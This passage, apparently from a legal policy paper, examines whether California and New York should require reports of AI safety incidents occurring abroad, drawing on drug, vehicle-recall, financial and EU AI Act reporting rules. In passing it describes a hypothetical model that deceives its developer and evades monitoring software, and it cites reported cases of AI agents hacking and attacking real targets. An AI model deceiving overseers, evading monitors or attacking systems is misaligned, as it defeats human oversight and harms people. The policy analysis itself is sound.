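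The company has to report even if it doubts that the drug caused the reaction, and the report doesn't count as an admission that it did. SB 53's reporting section has no such disclaimer, and a developer that loses control of a model must report only if the loss *caused* an injury. The drug rule also limits paperwork on foreign cases. Companies must send routine reports on milder reactions every quarter or year, but these generally leave out reactions from foreign sales, so the FDA receives reports of the alarming cases abroad without the milder ones.

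**Vehicles.** In 1999 and 2000, Ford replaced Firestone tyres on its cars in Saudi Arabia and several other countries before the same problem led to a recall in the United States. Congress responded with the TREAD Act of 2000. In *Reporting of Information About Foreign Safety Recalls and Campaigns*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, proposed rules to implement the Act.

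A manufacturer must report when it decides to hold a recall abroad and, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), when it receives "written notification" that a foreign government has ordered one. Both triggers leave a document that NHTSA can request later. NHTSA's *Foreign Recalls and Campaigns* says the report must name the similar American model and explain why the company isn't recalling it too. NHTSA's *Reports, Forms, and Recordkeeping Requirements* describes a separate early-warning programme that also collects information on deaths and serious injuries abroad in similar vehicles.

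The definition of "substantially similar" in Center for Auto Safety's *49 CFR Part 579* is broad. A foreign car qualifies if it uses the same platform, or basic structure, as one on sale in the United States, even if it has a different name and body. Foreign equipment qualifies if it shares a single component with a U.S. product and that component does the same job in both.

**Financial firms.** New York's cybersecurity rule covers incidents at a licensed firm's affiliates anywhere in the world, but only if they matter to the firm itself. The firm must report an incident that affects it and that it must also report to another government or supervisory body, one that is reasonably likely to do material harm to its operations, or one that puts ransomware on a material part of its systems. If hackers shut down a Singapore affiliate whose computers also process claims for a New York insurer,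 the insurer has 72 hours to report the attack. If those computers served only customers in Singapore, the insurer would probably not have to report it.

**AI models in Europe.** The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office even if it is based outside the EU, in which case it must also appoint a representative there. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition does not expressly require the victims to be in Europe, although a developer could argue that the law exists to protect the EU's market and public.

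The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. A signatory has 2 days to make an initial report on an infrastructure disruption, 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The 5-day deadline covers the copying of model weights even if no one is hurt. A signatory with customers in both the EU and California whose model weights were stolen would have to report the theft to EU regulators within 5 days, but might never have to report it to California.

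### What the foreign event has to be connected to

In all four regimes the event can happen anywhere, but the company or its product must have a link to the jurisdiction that requires the report. None of them would require a report from the laboratory in the test case if it made drugs or cars instead of AI and had no American sales or licence. The EU's rule wouldn't apply either, because the laboratory uses its model only internally and hasn't put it on the market.

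The link also lets the regulator punish companies that don't report. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug if the company doesn't keep records and make reports, and a New York bank could lose its licence for failing to report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't license models, so a foreign developer that conceals an incident risks a fine but wouldn't automatically lose access to customers. New York comes closer to licensing because large developers must register before operating there.

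### A business link or a similar-model test

California could remove the uncertainty about incidents abroad with one sentence: "A frontier developer that does business in this state shall report any critical safety incident, wherever it occurs." The legislature would then have to define "doing business". California's tax code does this partly with a sales threshold, originally $500,000 a year and since raised for inflation. A similar threshold would exclude a company whose only user in California is unauthorised. It should count only sales of AI products, because a company that sells only phones in California has a good constitutional objection to being sued there over its models.

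Research done in the state is another possible link. A ballot initiative proposal on the California Attorney General's website asserts the state's power over "businesses conducting research and development in California". That would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not a foreign laboratory that only sells to Californians, so a sales link is more useful for incident reports.

A business clause would not cover the laboratory in the test case, and by adopting one California would lose the small chance that a court would read the present law to cover that laboratory. But the clause would clearly require a foreign company that sells an older model in Los Angeles to report an injury caused by a newer model that it has never released. New York could get the same result by making its scope clause depend on the developer's business instead of each model's.

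If legislators thought that went too far, they could borrow the carmakers' test and require reports only on models "substantially similar" to one on sale in the state. A model's original training run is the closest equivalent to a car's platform. Suppose a laboratory spends 1.2 × 10^26 operations training a model that it sells in Los Angeles, then trains a copy for another 1.8 × 10^26 operations without releasing it. The two models share 40% of the unreleased model's total of 3 × 10^26 operations. If the unreleased model starts deceiving its developer, the one on sale is worth checking too.

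Two models can also share a fault without sharing a training run. If the laboratory in Event C used the same software to monitor a different model that it sold in Los Angeles, that model might also be able to hide from the software. A platform test would not cover this case, but the broader test for car equipment would, because the monitoring software is a common component with the same function.

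The laboratory in the test case sells no model in either state, so a similarity test wouldn't cover it. But the test would be useful even in years without incidents. Carmakers send NHTSA an annual list of foreign vehicles that are substantially similar to American ones. If New York required a similar list of AI models in its disclosure statements, the office would at least know which unreleased models a registered developer has.

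The states could also copy the rule that a foreign government's order triggers a report. A developer with customers in California would have five working days to tell Cal OES that a foreign regulator had ordered it to suspend or repair a model. Cal OES wouldn't have to prove what happened at a hospital abroad before treating the report as credible, because a government with access to the evidence would already have acted on it.

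### Affiliates

A foreign laboratory's subsidiary in San Francisco currently doesn't have to report an incident if it didn't train the model. Extending the reporting duty to affiliates would change that. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already count affiliates when calculating a developer's revenue, so the legislatures would only need to add them to the reporting provisions.

A subsidiary, however, may know very little. A twenty-person office that sells phones in San Francisco can't order the parent company's engineers to hand over their logs, and the law of the parent's country may forbid the engineers to share them. A fair rule would require the subsidiary to report what it knows and what it can learn by asking. It could also require the subsidiary to record that it asked, much as drug companies must record unsuccessful attempts to get more information about a reaction.

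New York's cybersecurity rule suggests another limit: covering an affiliate's incident only if it matters in the state. An AI incident might matter there if the subsidiary uses or sells the model, or helps to monitor it. This would exclude the phone shop but cover engineers in Palo Alto. The laboratory in the test case has no office in either state and apparently no subsidiary there, so this option wouldn't require it to report.

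### Companies that learn of someone else's incident

Of these options, only a duty on developers and cloud companies inside the state could require anyone to report the events in the test case. If the thief in Event A runs the stolen weights on servers in San Jose, the duty would apply to the cloud company because it is in California, even though the laboratory isn't. If OpenAI learned of Event B from a Paris Call alert, it would have to pass the alert to Cal OES.

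The drug rule places a similar duty on a distributor named on a drug's label, which must report serious and unexpected reactions itself or send them to the drug's main company within five days. American online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. An AI rule could likewise depend on actual knowledge, with immunity for anyone who reports in good faith.

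Federal law would restrict what a cloud company could include in a report. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that store data for the public from giving a government their customers' files or account records without legal process. An exception covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious physical injury, but a theft that has hurt nobody might not qualify. A state could ask the company to report only that it has found what appears to be a stolen frontier model on its servers, without identifying the customer. The attorney general could then use a subpoena or warrant to get the rest.

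A knowledge-based duty also gives companies a reason not to investigate. A cloud company that investigates suspicious customers will find more to report than one that doesn't, and its customers may dislike that. Developers would worry about many reports based on gossip about rivals. Limiting the duty to incidents that the company has confirmed from its own records, or learned of from the developer or a government, would exclude most of the gossip. But it would also exclude what an engineer hears about Event C from a former colleague, which is probably how news of it would leak.

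### Agreements and federal rules

Neither state can order a foreign government to share its incident reports, but either could seek an agreement to share them. If the laboratory's home country had its own reporting law, Cal OES could learn of Event B through such an agreement without California requiring the laboratory to report it. The Constitution forbids states to make some agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents, but it leaves them some room to cooperate. In 2020, a federal trial court rejected the Trump administration's challenge to California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets.

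A foreign regulator asked to share confidential reports would probably expect something in return. New York could offer its own reports, but California has no clear authority to send any. A small amendment adding "foreign authorities with which the office has a confidentiality agreement" to SB 53's list of recipients would make an agreement much easier to negotiate.

The last option is to rely on a federal reporting standard. According to the text on CounselStack, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," SB 53's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard instead. After that, violating the federal standard also violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance can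 become binding on a developer that chooses it. If the standard later becomes too weak, Cal OES must revoke the designation.

A federal standard could cover more foreign developers than a state can, but it would help with the test case only if it applied to a laboratory with no American business. It could also leave California with less information than it gets now. The standard doesn't have to require reports to the state, so a developer could report an incident in Lagos to the federal government without telling Cal OES. New York avoids this by requiring copies of federal reports, and California should do the same.

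California could also let Cal OES designate foreign standards, which SB 53 doesn't currently allow. A European developer with customers in California could then send one report to both the EU and the state. The EU code's 15-day deadline for serious harm to health is the same as California's for an injury, and its deadline for stolen weights is stricter. New York would have more trouble accepting the EU's deadlines, because several are longer than its own 72-hour limit.

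### What California is considering

California's current proposals would widen incident reporting considerably, but the published descriptions don't mention foreign laboratories.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 asked the Government Operations Agency to study changes to the state's AI safety laws, including a broader definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those that large developers had recently reported. The order also discusses independent verification of developers' safety claims. Earlier that month, Governor Newsom had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditor bills described in the previous section.

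The order doesn't mention incidents abroad. But the recent incidents include the British test in which Claude attacked real targets, so a definition that covered them all would cover at least one event in another country. The new definition would presumably also cover unreleased models, because the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face ran mostly on one. However, Anthropic and OpenAI are both Californian, and the order doesn't indicate whether the definition would cover a laboratory with no link to the state.

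The agency's report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California summarised it as proposing expanded incident reporting, mandatory standards for "all AI companies", and state power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The summary doesn't mention foreign incidents or models never offered in California. If a new law didn't specify its territorial reach, courts would apply the same presumption against extraterritoriality to "all AI companies" as to SB 53's "a frontier developer", even though both phrases sound worldwide.

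Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum standard, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its mandate doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident or the law's territorial reach. It must consider international and federal thresholds, and whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered. Outside verification matters most for foreign models, because their developers may publish no training figures.

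A lower compute threshold could do more to cover foreign models than any change to the definition of an incident. If California adopted the EU's figure of 10^25 operations, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen3-Max would be above it and DeepSeek-V3 below, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The law would still apply only to developers with a link to California. The legislature left room for such a change when it found that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

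Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on 7 December 2026, so it is at the very start of the legislative process. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would make loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer reportable. Developers would have 24 hours to report, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

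The summary doesn't mention foreign incidents, a territorial link or the theft of model weights without injury. Event B would probably be reportable even if no patient had been hurt, as long as the act applied to the laboratory. Event A might still fall outside the definition.

AB 1 would also change the definition of a large developer from a company with more than $500 million in revenue to one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The laboratory in the test case could have no revenue, and would then face no fine under the current definition. It would meet the new definition if it trained its model on 50,000 chips for 174 days, as in the previous section's example, at $2 per chip per hour, because the computing alone would cost about $420 million. California would still have to show that the act applied to the laboratory and that a court had jurisdiction.

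Moses notes that most California bills take effect in the January after they pass, so AB 1 would normally start in 2028 if it passed in 2027. An urgency clause could make it take effect sooner but would need a two-thirds vote. The day AB 1 was introduced, lawmakers also announced a wider package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requirements for emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The package's published outline doesn't mention foreign laboratories either. If such a moratorium stopped work only in California, the state would have more reason to want to know what laboratories elsewhere were doing.

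### Should a state ask for these reports?

The strongest reason to ask for reports of foreign incidents is that they can provide early warning. In 1961 the FDA was deciding whether to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, saw a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug and asked the manufacturer for more evidence. The delay kept thalidomide off the American market until doctors in other countries discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Similarly, if a foreign laboratory found that its model could evade a common kind of monitoring, developers in San Francisco would want to check their own models promptly.

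But Kelsey could refuse to approve the drug, and Cal OES has no such power over AI models. How useful a warning is therefore depends on what else the agency can do with it. After Event A or B, it could tell hospitals and power companies what to look for. After Event C, it could do little beyond alerting federal officials and other developers. Foreign reports would be more useful if AB 1 passed, because Cal OES could then order developers to contain an incident.

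Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Most of the work of getting it from abroad would fall to the agency, which might have to translate reports and check them with unfamiliar hospitals. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says Illinois has also enacted an incident-reporting law, so developers would have to report to several agencies. If the three states agreed on one form, this would add little work for a developer.

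Enforcement is a more serious problem. If California explicitly required reports from every laboratory in the world, conscientious companies might comply and the others would ignore the requirement. The state would then have a biased sample of incidents. Voluntary reporting would have the same bias, but nobody would expect the reports to be complete.

A leaked report can also do damage. An account of Event C might explain how a model evaded its monitoring, which would help attackers and careless imitators. A report on stolen weights could reveal a weakness that the laboratory hasn't fixed. The agency can reduce this danger, but not remove it, by accepting a short initial report and getting the technical details later through a more secure channel.

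Critics could also object that states would be interfering in diplomacy. The United States and China have announced their own channel for AI incidents, and a Chinese laboratory that received demands from California and New York might reasonably wonder who speaks for the United States. If Shanghai similarly required Anthropic to report every theft or deception involving models it had never offered in China, Anthropic would probably refuse, and most Californian legislators would support the refusal.

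These objections are strong against a worldwide duty but much weaker against a duty on companies that sell AI in the state. American companies already have such a duty in Europe, where they must report serious incidents to the European Union if they sell their most powerful models there. California would do better to require reports from developers that do business in the state, including reports about their unreleased models, and to place a narrow duty on local companies that confirm someone else's incident. It would do better to seek reports from laboratories like the one in the test case through agreements and voluntary disclosure.
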